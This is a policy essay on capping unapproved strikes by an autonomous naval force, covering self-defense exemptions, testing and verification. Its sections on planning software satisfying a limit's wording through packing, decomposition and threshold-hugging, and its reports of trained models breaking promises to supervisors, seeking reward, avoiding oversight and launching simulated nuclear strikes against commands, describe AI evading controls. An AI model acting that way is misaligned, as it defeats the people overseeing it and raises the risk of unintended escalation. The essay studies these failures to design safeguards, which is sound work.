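Speed helps distinguish missiles and drones from crewed aircraft at the extremes. No crewed aircraft in service flies like a ballistic missile falling on its target, and few fighters can fly as slowly as a propeller-driven Shahed. But cruise missiles and crewed jets fly at similar speeds, and drones are getting faster. ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026) reports that 77 of the 158 drones Russia launched one night in November had jet engines.

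### From the missile to the command post

Suppose a neighbor's missile boat fires at one of the strait force's uncrewed boats from 20 km away, with help from a truck-mounted launcher on the shore. The force could respond in four ways.

| Response | Time before it is too late | Treatment under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept the missile | 80 seconds, at 250 meters a second | Exempt |
| Sink the boat that fired | Minutes, if the boat has more missiles | Approval, unless people are in danger |
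| Strike the launcher across the border | Perhaps ten minutes, before it drives away | One of the 4 strikes, if any remain |
| Strike the command post behind the attack | Days | Always needs approval |

Exempting missile interception from the cap is easy to justify. An approver who needs 10 minutes can't decide in time to stop a missile that arrives in 80 seconds, and shooting down the target kills nobody if it really is a missile.

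It is harder to decide whether the exemption should cover sinking the attacking boat. Suppose the boat carries eight missiles and has fired two. If the force can stop 90 percent of the other six, it should expect 0.6 hits on its own uncrewed boats, so firing at once would save a little more than half a boat on average. It would also kill perhaps 30 sailors and sink a foreign warship, a target that the force's restricted list lets only the defense minister approve. A government should prefer to lose the uncrewed boat. But if the force is escorting a ferry with 400 passengers, the same 0.6 hits could kill most of them, and the exemption should let the force fire on a boat that is still attacking the ferry.

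A naval officer would object that a force that only shoots at missiles, and never at whoever fires them, loses once it runs out of interceptors. Shaheds cost far less than Patriots, which supports this objection. But a person can still approve sinking the boat that fires the missiles, and interception gives them time to decide. If weapons arrive at 12 a minute and the force uses one interceptor on each, 150 interceptors last twelve and a half minutes, just long enough for an approver who takes 10 minutes. With only 60 interceptors, they last 5 minutes, and the government needs a faster approver or a bigger stock.

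The launcher on shore may be a lawful target in self-defense, but the neighbor would still see a strike on its territory. That strike should count toward the cap like any other, and the force would need approval if it had already used its 4 strikes or the launcher met another condition for approval, such as having a nuclear role. The command post isn't firing at anyone, and destroying it may look like an attempt to kill the neighbor's leaders. It will still be there later, so a minister has time to consider the strike.

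### Target, place or time

A drafter could define the self-defense exemption by what the force shoots at, where it shoots, or how long ago the enemy attacked. Each definition would exempt some attacks that are not self-defense and leave some defensive fire subject to the cap.

| Exempt | Too narrow when | A loophole when |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming munitions only | A speedboat full of explosives is both a boat and a weapon | The software labels a jet as a missile |
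| Anything within 20 km of the force | A boat fires from 40 km away | The force moves toward the border |
| Anything for 10 minutes after an attack | The first missile has not hit yet | One stray rocket starts the clock |

The place test gets looser as the force moves because the 20 km circle moves with it. If a boat is 5 km from the border, its circle would include a strip of foreign territory up to 15 km wide. A ship that follows its opponent into dangerous water, as the *Vincennes* did, can then describe almost anything it does there as self-defense. A zone fixed on the map and cut off at the border would prevent this. It would still include fishing boats, so place can't be the only test.

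The time test is the most dangerous. If all 60 craft could each fire once a minute with no limit on the total, a single stray rocket would permit 600 shots in ten minutes. Each new drone would restart the clock, so the exemption would last throughout a long attack. A Ukrainian officer told Kyiv Post during the May attack that drones had been "coming in waves for more than 30 hours".

Target is the best basis, with the other two as further conditions. For the strait force, a shot could be exempt if all of these are true:

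1. The force's own sensors show an uncrewed object on course to hit the force, or something it protects, within two minutes.
2. The shot will meet the object on the force's side of the border or over international waters.
3. The weapon is a gun or an interceptor that destroys itself if it misses.

The exemption for a boat attacking a ferry would be a separate clause that an officer switches on for each escort mission.

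Flight 655 would not have met the first condition, because it was climbing and would have passed over the ship. The Tornado might have met it, because it was descending to land near the battery. Civil flight plans and a map of the routes that friendly pilots use would help. The software should also hold fire on any object that might be crewed unless a person approves. Some real cruise missiles would then get through, which is acceptable for an uncrewed force but may not be for a ship with 300 people aboard.

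The log should include exempt shots even though they don't count toward the cap. The software could alert the approver after 20 of them without stopping the guns, because an opponent could exhaust a fixed ceiling by sending enough drones. But a force that has fired 20 times while no other sensor has seen an attack is probably shooting at something that isn't there, and a person should be able to turn its guns off. Planning software might also label an attack as defense to escape the cap, which is a good reason for the release check to apply these conditions using its own sensor data.

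### When both sides are defending themselves

Governments usually describe their strikes as responses to earlier attacks. On April 1, 2024, an Israeli airstrike hit an Iranian diplomatic building in Damascus and killed seven officers of the Revolutionary Guards. Iran launched drones and missiles at Israel on April 13 and told the UN that it was acting in self-defense under Article 51. Israel struck back near Isfahan and Tabriz on April 18, as CSIS's *The Iran-Israel Air Conflict, One Week In* describes. The exchange then stopped, perhaps because Iran's leaders had 12 days and Israel's had 5 to choose a response they thought the other side could tolerate.

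Software with a broad exemption wouldn't take that time. Suppose both sides' forces may strike any launcher that has fired on them, and they fire two missiles at each launcher to be sure. One stray missile then sets off the doubling exchange of a flash war. The strait force's cap would cut that exchange short only because the force's replies count as strikes. If the rule exempts return fire, the exchange keeps growing until one side runs out of missiles, even though neither side has logged a strike that counts as an attack under its own rules.

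Interception breaks this loop because destroying an incoming missile gives the other side nothing to retaliate for. The exception is an interceptor that misses and lands in another country. On November 15, 2022, during a Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and early reports blamed Russia. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders had concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defense missile. An autonomous system programmed to return fire would have had to identify who fired the missile within minutes.

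## Keeping planning software from working around the cap

The release check blocks plans that break the rule, but it can't block a plan that follows the rule's wording and still does what the drafter wanted to prevent. Planning software under a cap will tend to propose such plans.

Suppose the strait force's limit counted "engagements", the unit in the UN draft, instead of launches, and allowed 4 in 6 hours. The planning software scores possible plans by military value, discards those the check would refuse, and proposes the highest-scoring plan left. An engagement uses a quarter of the allowance whether it has one aim point (a spot where a weapon should land) and destroys one target, or has 5 and destroys 5. The software therefore proposes 4 engagements with 5 aim points each, and the force hits 20 targets without asking anyone.

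Nobody has to program the software to cheat, and it needs no intent to deceive. It solves the problem its developers gave it, which is to

maximize *V* subject to *C* ≤ 4,

where *V* is the plan's military value and *C* is the number of engagements. The risk of escalation appears in neither term, so adding to it costs the plan nothing. If crews usually plan one target at a time, the number of engagements is a fair guide to how much damage a force is doing. It stops being one when software picks the plans that do the most per engagement. A cap may even make single attacks larger, because without it the software might have spread the same 20 targets over two days.

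### Plans that comply

Decomposition means splitting one large action into small ones that each stay under a limit. Threshold-hugging means planning actions to fall just below the level at which the force would need approval. The table lists both, along with two other ways to satisfy a limit's wording.

| Limit | A plan that complies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 engagements in 6 hours | Packing: 5 aim points in each | 20 targets hit |
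| 4 launches in any 6 hours | Decomposition: 12 radars in three groups of 4 | A whole network gone in a little over 12 hours |
| Approval above 5 expected civilian casualties | Decomposition: three strikes at 4 each instead of one at 12 | The same 12 casualties, and no request |
| Approval within 50 km of a nuclear site | Threshold-hugging: aim 50.6 km away, with 0.5 km allowed for error | Every strike as close as the rule permits |
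| Approval for a new target class | Substitution: cut the power line that feeds a radar of a new class | The radar stops working |

Some plans like these are harmless. If the software moves an aim point from 48 km to 51 km, it has done what the drafter wanted.

Threshold-hugging is more dangerous when the limit applies to an estimate. If a strike would really cause about 7 civilian casualties and estimates typically miss by 2 in either direction, one version of the plan has about a 16 percent chance of passing a cap of 5. If the software tries 20 versions, each with a slightly different weapon, angle or time, the chance that at least one passes is about 97 percent. The software then proposes the version with the lowest estimate, which is lower than the others only by chance. These figures assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed and that the changes don't affect the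 real number of casualties.

A separate program could make a fresh estimate after the software has chosen. About 15 percent of such strikes would then get through, but only if a plan that fails the fresh estimate goes to a person. If it goes back for another try, the software will soon find a version that passes both estimates.

### The limit of 30 in Iraq

People plan around limits too. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for a planned airstrike likely to kill about 30 civilians or more. Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, said in CBS News' *Bombing Afghanistan* (2007) that killing up to 29 people in a strike on Saddam Hussein was "not a problem", but a strike expected to kill 30 had to go to Rumsfeld or President Bush.

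Garlasco wrote in an email quoted in Salon's *When is an accidental civilian death not an accident?* (2007) that about 300 targets were above the threshold in January 2003. The Air Force then adjusted bomb angles, fuzes and tonnage, and the number fell to about 25. A senior officer quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* said 24 to 28 remained after planners dropped many targets and changed the plans for others.

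At least part of this was the rule working properly. A former battalion commander explains in War on the Rocks that when expected harm exceeds the threshold, American commanders are supposed to modify the attack or abandon it. A smaller bomb, or a fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground, can save lives. But planners could also have stopped adjusting a strike as soon as the estimate reached 29, and Salon reports that the estimates relied on outdated population figures. None of these accounts gives the number of strikes that ended up just under 30 or the deaths they caused, so the drop from 300 to 25 is consistent with both careful planning and doing just enough to get under the threshold.

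Leaders approved almost every strike above the threshold. *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* (Gordon, 2003) reports that the air commander, General Michael Moseley, said commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and all were approved. Garlasco recalled two refusals, both for buildings with foreign journalists inside. The totals may differ because Garlasco was describing the list before the war and Moseley the whole campaign. Near-total approval could mean that leaders barely reviewed the proposals, or that planners proposed only strikes they knew leaders would accept.

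Labeling a raid "time-sensitive" was an easier way to avoid the approval requirement. Officials quoted in The New York Times' *Errors Are Seen in Early Attacks on Iraqi Leaders* (2004) said that time-sensitive raids did not need this approval, and that they included every raid on an Iraqi leader. That contradicts Garlasco's example of Saddam Hussein. All 50 of those raids missed their intended targets, and the four that Human Rights Watch studied killed 42 civilians. If the strait force's rule has an exception for urgent targets, someone other than the planner must decide which targets are urgent.

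Forces can also stretch a permission to respond. From mid-2002, allied aircraft dropped 606 bombs on 391 targets in southern Iraq. Officials presented the strikes as reactions to Iraqi violations of a no-flight zone, but Gordon reports that they followed a plan called Southern Focus and prepared the way for the invasion. Moseley said the Iraqis might have fired more often because allied planes were flying more patrols. Planning software could use the strait force's self-defense exemption to get around the cap by sending patrols where they are likely to draw fire. An officer, rather than the software, should therefore choose the patrol routes near the border.

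### Small deposits and small advances

American banks must report cash transactions over $10,000. A customer with $27,000 might avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000, a practice known as structuring (Federal Criminal Defense Advocates, *31 U.S. Code § 5324*). The law counters this by requiring a bank to add together the cash deposits it knows one person has made in a day, so three $9,000 deposits on the same day trigger a report. The U.S. Code also makes it a crime to split transactions "for the purpose of evading" the report, with up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw. The money itself may be legal (Combs, 2026, *Structuring Transactions to Evade Reporting Requirements*), just as each strike in a split-up attack may be lawful.

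The first remedy is easy to apply in software, which only has to add. The second doesn't work for planning software, because a court can ask why a customer made three deposits, but the software has no motive beyond optimizing its score. A government could instead apply the test to people, by forbidding officers and developers to configure the software to avoid requests for approval.

*Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) describes how states gain territory through a series of limited changes that a rival can't easily reverse, each too minor to be worth a war. Examples include China's patrols and construction around the Spratly Islands and the border fences that Russia has gradually moved forward in Georgia. The method appeals most when the rival would lose a lot by retaliating, the change takes little effort, and the rival does not expect more to follow.

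The strait force could appear to be doing this even if its government wanted only to guard the strait. At 4 strikes every six hours, it could make 112 in a week without breaking the rate limit. Maass warns that frequent, brazen steps make a state's aims look unlimited. A Council on Foreign Relations study of "gray zone" attacks, which fall short of open war, finds that no single red line turns them into a crisis. Governments make that decision politically, and they consider the cumulative effect among other things. The neighbor will therefore consider the total number of strikes, even if the cap doesn't limit it.

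Staying below a line protects a force only if the rival tolerates actions below it. A reviewer for South Asian Voices argues that India and Pakistan don't fit the theory of cautious advances because both are willing to use force when they have the opportunity.

### What trained models have done

If planning software is built on a trained AI model, the model may also have learned to pursue whatever its training measured, even where that differs from what commanders want.

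Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested language models for this tendency, which they call reward-seeking. They trained two copies of each model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores a model's work during training) rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then worked on a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and was pushed to break that promise in order to finish.

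The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what the grader supposedly wanted. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested a separate open model that others had trained to cheat on its tests. That training raised the grader's average influence on the model's coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

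This evidence comes from coding tasks and a few office-like dilemmas, not from fielded military planning software. The o3 versions tested had received no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Two of the four main coding tests gave mixed evidence of a rise during training. Much military planning software may not use a language model at all.

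The result is still relevant to writing a cap, because the documents described the leaders' wishes as well as the grader's. An order such as "defend the strait without starting a war" may have little effect on software that was rewarded in training for destroying targets. Researchers have also found AI models acting to avoid oversight, so a drafter should not rely on the planning software's own reports of compliance.

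### Counting more of what a plan does

Counting launches already prevents the 20-target plan, unless one missile can hit several targets. Some missiles release several guided munitions, so the software should count either a plan's launches or its aim points toward the cap, whichever number is larger. Two missiles fired at one launcher then count as 2, and one missile with five guided munitions counts as 5. The plan with 4 engagements and 20 aim points counts as 20 and goes to the approver.

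The software's next-best option would be to use larger warheads, which the drafter can discourage by weighting them to count for more against the cap. Each correction like this makes the rule longer, and a commander in a crisis may no longer be able to work out how much of the allowance is left.

Decomposition over time needs a different remedy, such as grouping related strikes. The rule could require approval for the fifth strike on any one air-defense network, however slowly the force attacks it. Deciding which strikes are related is difficult. If the software links any two strikes within 10 km and 24 hours of each other, a chain of unrelated strikes 9 km apart becomes a single operation that may run the length of the coast. Strikes 11 km apart would escape the rule even if they were related. An officer would have to correct the groups. Grouping should only add to the count, because counting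 a group as one act would bring back the packing problem.

The rule could also limit total expected harm, as Israel briefly did in Gaza. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports that an order on October 7, 2023, let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. A second order the next night allowed all strikes together to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, enough for 25 strikes at the maximum or 100 that each endangered 5 people. Military officials called the daily limit a precaution to cap the number of strikes. The military removed it two days later.

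Two days are too few to tell whether a cumulative limit restrains anyone, but the episode shows some of its weaknesses. The limit can be high enough to permit enormous harm, and leaders can drop it under pressure. Its reliability also depends on the estimates used to apply it. Israeli officers often guessed how many people were in a building from phone use across the neighborhood, and the military rarely counted the dead afterwards.

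Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the newspaper that officers might treat the figure of 500 as a quota they had to reach. Planning software that maximizes military value under a cap on the total will reach that cap whenever it has enough targets.

### What the planner can see

Knight Capital's losses suggest that the count belongs outside the planner, but the drafter must still decide whether the planner can read it. A planner that can read the count can time its strikes for when the allowance renews, while one that can't might start a 12-strike attack that the check stops after 4. Stopping partway could be the worst outcome, because the neighbor has been attacked and most of its radars still work.

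The planner should submit the whole plan, including later phases, before the first launch, and the check should count all of it toward the cap. Developers should avoid retraining the planner on the record of which plans passed, since that would teach it to satisfy the cap's wording. The drawback is that the planner will keep proposing plans the check rejects.

### Clusters just below the line

If planning software keeps choosing plans that barely clear a threshold, the log will show too many plans just on the permitted side. Suppose the threshold is 50 km from a nuclear site, and the log contains 40 strikes between 50 and 60 km away. The ring from 50 to 55 km is slightly smaller than the ring from 55 to 60 km, so if targets were spread evenly, about 19 of the 40 would fall in the inner ring. Thirty or more would fall there by chance less than one time in 1,000.

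But targets are spread unevenly. A port may happen to lie 52 km from a reactor, or the planner may have moved its aim points outward to keep them outside the perimeter. A cluster gives an officer reason to open the files, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. A force that rarely fires may also take years to log 40 such strikes, so reviewers should include plans from exercises.

### One person for the whole plan

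The most general defense is to show the approver the full plan for the next day, with its purpose, a map and the running totals, and ask whether they would accept it as a single operation. An approver who sees 12 radars on one map will recognize an attack on an air-defense network, even if the software has divided it into parts.

This takes a lot of staff time. If a review takes an hour and the software revises its plan every two hours, reviews take 12 hours a day, more than one officer can do well. But the American military has been cutting staff in related jobs. Former officials told Talking Points Memo that most commands now have at most one adviser on reducing civilian harm, and that Central Command cut its team of 10 to one before restoring "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. Those advisers dealt with civilian deaths, not escalation, but a government that cuts them may not pay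 for people to study plans that already comply with the rules.

A government short of reviewers could reserve whole-plan review for operations that continue past the first six hours or strike the same kind of target again. Approval of a plan should lapse if the software later adds a target or moves a strike to another district.

### Secret and varying limits

A drafter might try to keep software from planning to just under the limit by hiding the limit or changing it. Secrecy also makes it harder for an opponent to use up the allowance with decoys. But a force that repeatedly pauses after its fourth strike reveals the limit, and software that learns from refusals can work it out too.

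A varying limit is harder to learn. The software could draw a number from 2 to 6 at random for each six-hour period, which keeps the average at 4. But a commander who needs 4 strikes for an operation would have a 40 percent chance of being stopped partway through. The neighbor could also no longer tell that a person had approved a fifth strike.

Commanders need a limit they can plan around, so it is better to keep the cap fixed and make the reviews unpredictable. The check could give each permitted strike a 10 percent chance of being sent to the approver, together with the rest of the plan. A group of 4 strikes would then have a 34 percent chance of at least one review, and an attack split into 12 would have a 72 percent chance. Splitting an attack into more pieces would therefore make it more likely that a person sees it. The reviews would also delay about one in ten ordinary strikes, including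 some on launchers that will drive away before the approver answers.

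## Testing whether a cap works

A cap that seems well designed can still fail because the limit is set at the wrong level, the approver is overloaded, or an opponent has found a way around it. Testing a cap requires running the same force through the same scenarios with and without it and comparing the results. The best-known wargames and simulations of military AI did not include that comparison, so a government that wants to know whether a cap works will have to run its own tests.

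### A test plan for the strait force

The government should first write down the harm it wants to prevent. For the strait force, that might be "the neighbor widens the war because of strikes that no person approved". "Too many strikes" would be a worse choice, because a force that never fired would pass the test.

Testers then need at least four measures, because a bad cap can do well on any one of them.

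| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved escalatory acts | Reviewers judge each act without knowing whether the cap was on | A force that never fires scores zero |
| Wrongly blocked acts | Reviewers pick out the holds that served no purpose | A cap of 1,000 strikes blocks nothing |
| Approval delay | Time from request to decision, including the slowest tenth | A careless approver looks efficient |
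| Losses caused by the cap | Losses with the cap minus losses without it | A weak opponent makes any cap look cheap |

Reviewers have to decide which acts were escalatory without relying on the release check's definition. The check blocks whatever that definition covers, so if testers used the same definition, the cap would get a perfect score even if the definition left out early-warning radars.

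The next step is to run the fights in pairs that differ only in the cap. War on the Rocks describes "analytic" wargames that work this way, with controlled variables and enough repetition to measure an effect. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, changed the rules of a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. Testers could add a cap to such a game as another rule.

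Suppose the force commits an unapproved escalatory act in 20 percent of runs without the cap and 5 percent with it. Testers would need about 75 runs of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level. With ten of each, they would expect two bad runs without the cap and one or none with it, a difference that could easily be luck.

An opposing team that knows the whole rule should then try to exploit it. The team could earn points for drawing the 4 strikes onto decoys, attacking while requests pile up, or provoking defensive fire that lands across the border. Testers should also run the same fights against a team that doesn't know the rule. The difference between the results shows how much the force depends on keeping the rule secret.

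Testers should repeat these tests with links that are working, slow, split into groups or dead, and with data that is accurate or contains an old map, a false position or a late count. Running each pairing against two different opposing teams, with the cap on and off, makes 64 combinations. At 75 runs each, the total is 4,800 runs, which is practical in simulation but not with real boats.

Officers can't sit through 4,800 runs, so they should play the approver in a smaller set, working full shifts. Testers can then program a simulated approver with the delays and mistakes measured in those runs. They should use live trials for the combinations that did worst in simulation.

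Before the first run, the government should also decide what result would make it reject the cap. It might reject a cap that fails to halve unapproved escalatory acts or that results in more than two extra boats lost per clash. Otherwise, officials who already like the cap can find a reason to accept almost any result.

### Early wargames

In a 2020 wargame at RAND, both sides used large numbers of autonomous systems, and their speed led to escalation that nobody intended. According to an account of the game by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organization, China followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which bewildered the American players. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and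 the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths, and China fired missiles at their fleets.

An escalation threshold might have referred the decision to attack the cargo ship to a person. It probably would not have prevented the sinking of the submarine, because the American and Japanese side relied mainly on human decisions and chose to sink it. This was one game with one group of players, so it shows one way a war could escalate but not how likely that is.

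RAND also found that players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. A test of the strait force should therefore include a day when its commander raises the limit from 4 to 12, with a separate team playing the neighbor's leaders, who may take the change as a threat before the force has fired.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) replaced the players with language models. In each simulation, one model played eight fictional nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated to some degree, often in sudden jumps, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

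Rivera and colleagues' instructions let each nation take up to three actions a day, not counting messages, which amounts to a rate limit. But the researchers enforced it loosely and never changed the number, so the results can't show whether a limit of one would have kept the peace. A trade agreement and a nuclear strike also each counted as one action.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, play a war game about a fictional clash between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams recommended rules of engagement for a new AI weapon, and one option was to hold fire unless the president approved. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the same game separately.

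The design could not show whether that rule worked, because a team's first choices did not affect what happened next. Every team, whatever it had recommended, learned that the president had used the weapon and that it had killed Chinese militia members.

Some versions of the briefing listed the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding the list made GPT-4 choose the approval rule 24 percentage points less often. A drafter who puts "avoid escalation" third on a list for planning software may therefore make escalation more likely.

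### Simulations with newer models

Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to comparing behavior with and without restraint. They reran part of Rivera's game with a small open model, Mistral-7B, and scored each nation's actions for escalation. Telling the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the average score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 percent.

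Those effects are large for changes that were so easy to make. But both changes influenced which actions the model chose, whereas a cap limits which actions it can carry out, whatever it chooses. Elbaum and Panter ran each version ten times. They did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so nobody knows how restraint affected the nations' success.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. Each announced an intention, then chose an action that didn't have to match it. In 95 percent of games, both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing.

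Payne varied the scenario and the deadline, but not what a model could do without approval. The deadline results are still useful for planning a test. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had tried only scenarios without deadlines would have called it cautious. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

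Payne also built in accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had pushed an already extreme choice further. Tests of the strait force should include accidents both before and after the release check, because the check can block a corrupted order from the planning software but can't stop a launcher that fires by itself.

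*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models what a government should do in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. It asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

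The models' choices also varied with the country they advised. They chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that part of this difference may be sound strategy, since real countries have different nuclear doctrines. If the planner uses such a model, comparing one run with the cap to one run without it can't show whether the cap works, because two runs without the cap might differ just as much.

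### From a game to a fielded force

None of these studies tested an action cap. They also provide little evidence of how often a fielded force would escalate. The models chose national policy from a menu, while the strait force's planning software picks targets and may not contain a language model. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and they limit their findings to the model versions they tested. Developers have since released newer versions.

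Models are also doubtful substitutes for a particular enemy. When Lamparth and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, the results did not change significantly. Newer models may do better, but a tester would have to check that before using one to simulate the neighbor's president.

A model is much more useful on the opposing team, where it can try thousands of ways to beat the cap overnight. If one of them gets a fifth missile past the real release check, the weakness exists no matter who found it. Testers can then fix the weakness, though they can't tell from this how often a human enemy would find it.

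An instruction in a model's prompt to wait for approval is not a cap, because the model may disobey it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Testers should run the planner with the release check switched off to see how often it breaks the rule, and then with the check on to see whether any attempts succeed.

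### How many trials are enough

Suppose the strait force goes through 300 simulated clashes without breaking its cap. That doesn't prove it never will. If the true chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three.

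| Trials with no failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Elbaum and Panter's model took no nuclear actions in its ten runs with the de-escalation prompt. By this rule, it could still take nuclear action in about a quarter of such runs.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 to support the same claim. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. If 1 in 1,000 strikes were a serious mistake, a force making 16 cross-border strikes a day, the most its sliding window allows, would make a serious mistake about once every two months.

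The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of one scenario usually aren't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave thousands of answers to Jensen and colleagues' 76 escalation scenarios and never recommended using a nuclear weapon. Answers to the same scenario are related, so Jensen and colleagues treat the scenario as the unit of analysis. With *n* at 76, the upper bound on the rate of nuclear recommendations is about 4 percent of scenarios, and even that assumes the 76 are a random sample of the crises that might occur.

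A bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Three thousand runs without a failure in good weather with working radios don't show how often the cap would fail in fog with the radios jammed. If one sequence of decoys in a million defeats the release check, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an enemy who searches for it deliberately and finds it can use it every time. So testing against the opposing team matters more than another thousand ordinary runs, and engineers should prove what they can about the release check.

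### Logs, near misses and weapons reviews

Real operations would take far too long to supply the missing trials. A force that makes two cross-border strikes a month would need 125 years to reach 3,000.

Near misses build up faster than wrong strikes. A near miss is a wrong strike that a safeguard or luck prevented, as when the approver refuses a fifth strike because the "launcher" is a crane truck. If one mistaken target in 40 got past every safeguard, a force that made one wrong strike a year would also have 39 near misses, enough to show that the software mistakes crane trucks for launchers.

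The release check can log every block automatically, but it can't detect a strike that it wrongly allowed and happened to miss its target. People have to find those strikes by auditing a random sample of the permitted ones. Approvers also have to be willing to report their own mistakes. American pilots can send confidential reports to NASA instead of to the regulator that might punish them, and the strait force's approvers need something similar. Without it, a drop in reports could mean either that the force has improved or that officers have stopped reporting their mistakes.

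The incident repository in the Senate bill would collect such records within one country. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement through which rivals would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. It is modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Such a forum could help with the problem in Payne's games, where one side knew that its escalation was an accident and the other saw only an attack. The neighbor might not believe that an escalation was accidental, but it is more likely to if the two navies have discussed smaller incidents for years.

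Existing weapons reviews would catch some faults in a cap but don't assess whether it prevents escalation. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes three American processes. A legal review determines whether anyone could lawfully use the weapon. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials separately review whether an autonomous weapon meets Pentagon policy. Test and evaluation establishes what the weapon can do, and the comparison with and without the cap belongs there.

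All three work less well on software that changes often. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing a retrained model can take longer than building the next one, and that small changes in training data can alter its behavior considerably, so three thousand clean trials of version 7 are weak evidence about version 8. Wood and Hamilton suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies so that review runs alongside development. The release check should rarely need to change. After each update to the planner, testers could rerun the opposing team's best attacks first, then as much of the full set as time allows.

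### Could a rival check the cap?

The neighbor would be safer if it knew that the strait force stops at 4 strikes, but it would have trouble verifying this. Fujimoto and Benz explain that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. For example, two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked alike from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement, and no current method can show that a model will not cause a disaster.

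A cap is easier to inspect than a model because it is a short program that an engineer can read. The hard part is showing that all 60 craft are running it and will still be running it next week. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* lists possible ways to verify limits on military AI, including intrusive inspections, limits on features visible from outside, such as size or payload, and controls on computing hardware. Inspections are risky for a navy because a neighbor allowed to examine the release check could learn how to defeat it.

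Limits on visible features would work better for the strait. If only four of the boats carried missiles that could reach the far shore, with one missile each, a satellite could confirm it. The neighbor could then expect no more than four strikes before the boats reloaded, because the boats would be physically unable to launch more. But the government would also lose the option of a fifth strike, even when a person wanted one.

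The neighbor could also judge the force by its conduct. A fifth missile two seconds after the fourth would suggest that nobody had approved it, though someone might have approved it in advance. Establishing that the force reliably pauses would take longer. Even if it paused in all of 30 clashes, the neighbor could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it fails to pause in fewer than one clash in ten.

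### A cap on one side only

Since a rival can't easily verify a cap, a government has to decide whether to adopt one without knowing what its neighbor will do.

The argument for adopting a cap alone is that much of its benefit doesn't depend on whether the neighbor has one. A cap limits the damage from the force's own faults, and it can break a flash-war loop even if the other side's software has no limit. Restraint without a treaty has also held at times. Lamberth and Scharre cite the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union both refrained from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. They also find that an agreement's legal status seems to make little difference to its success.

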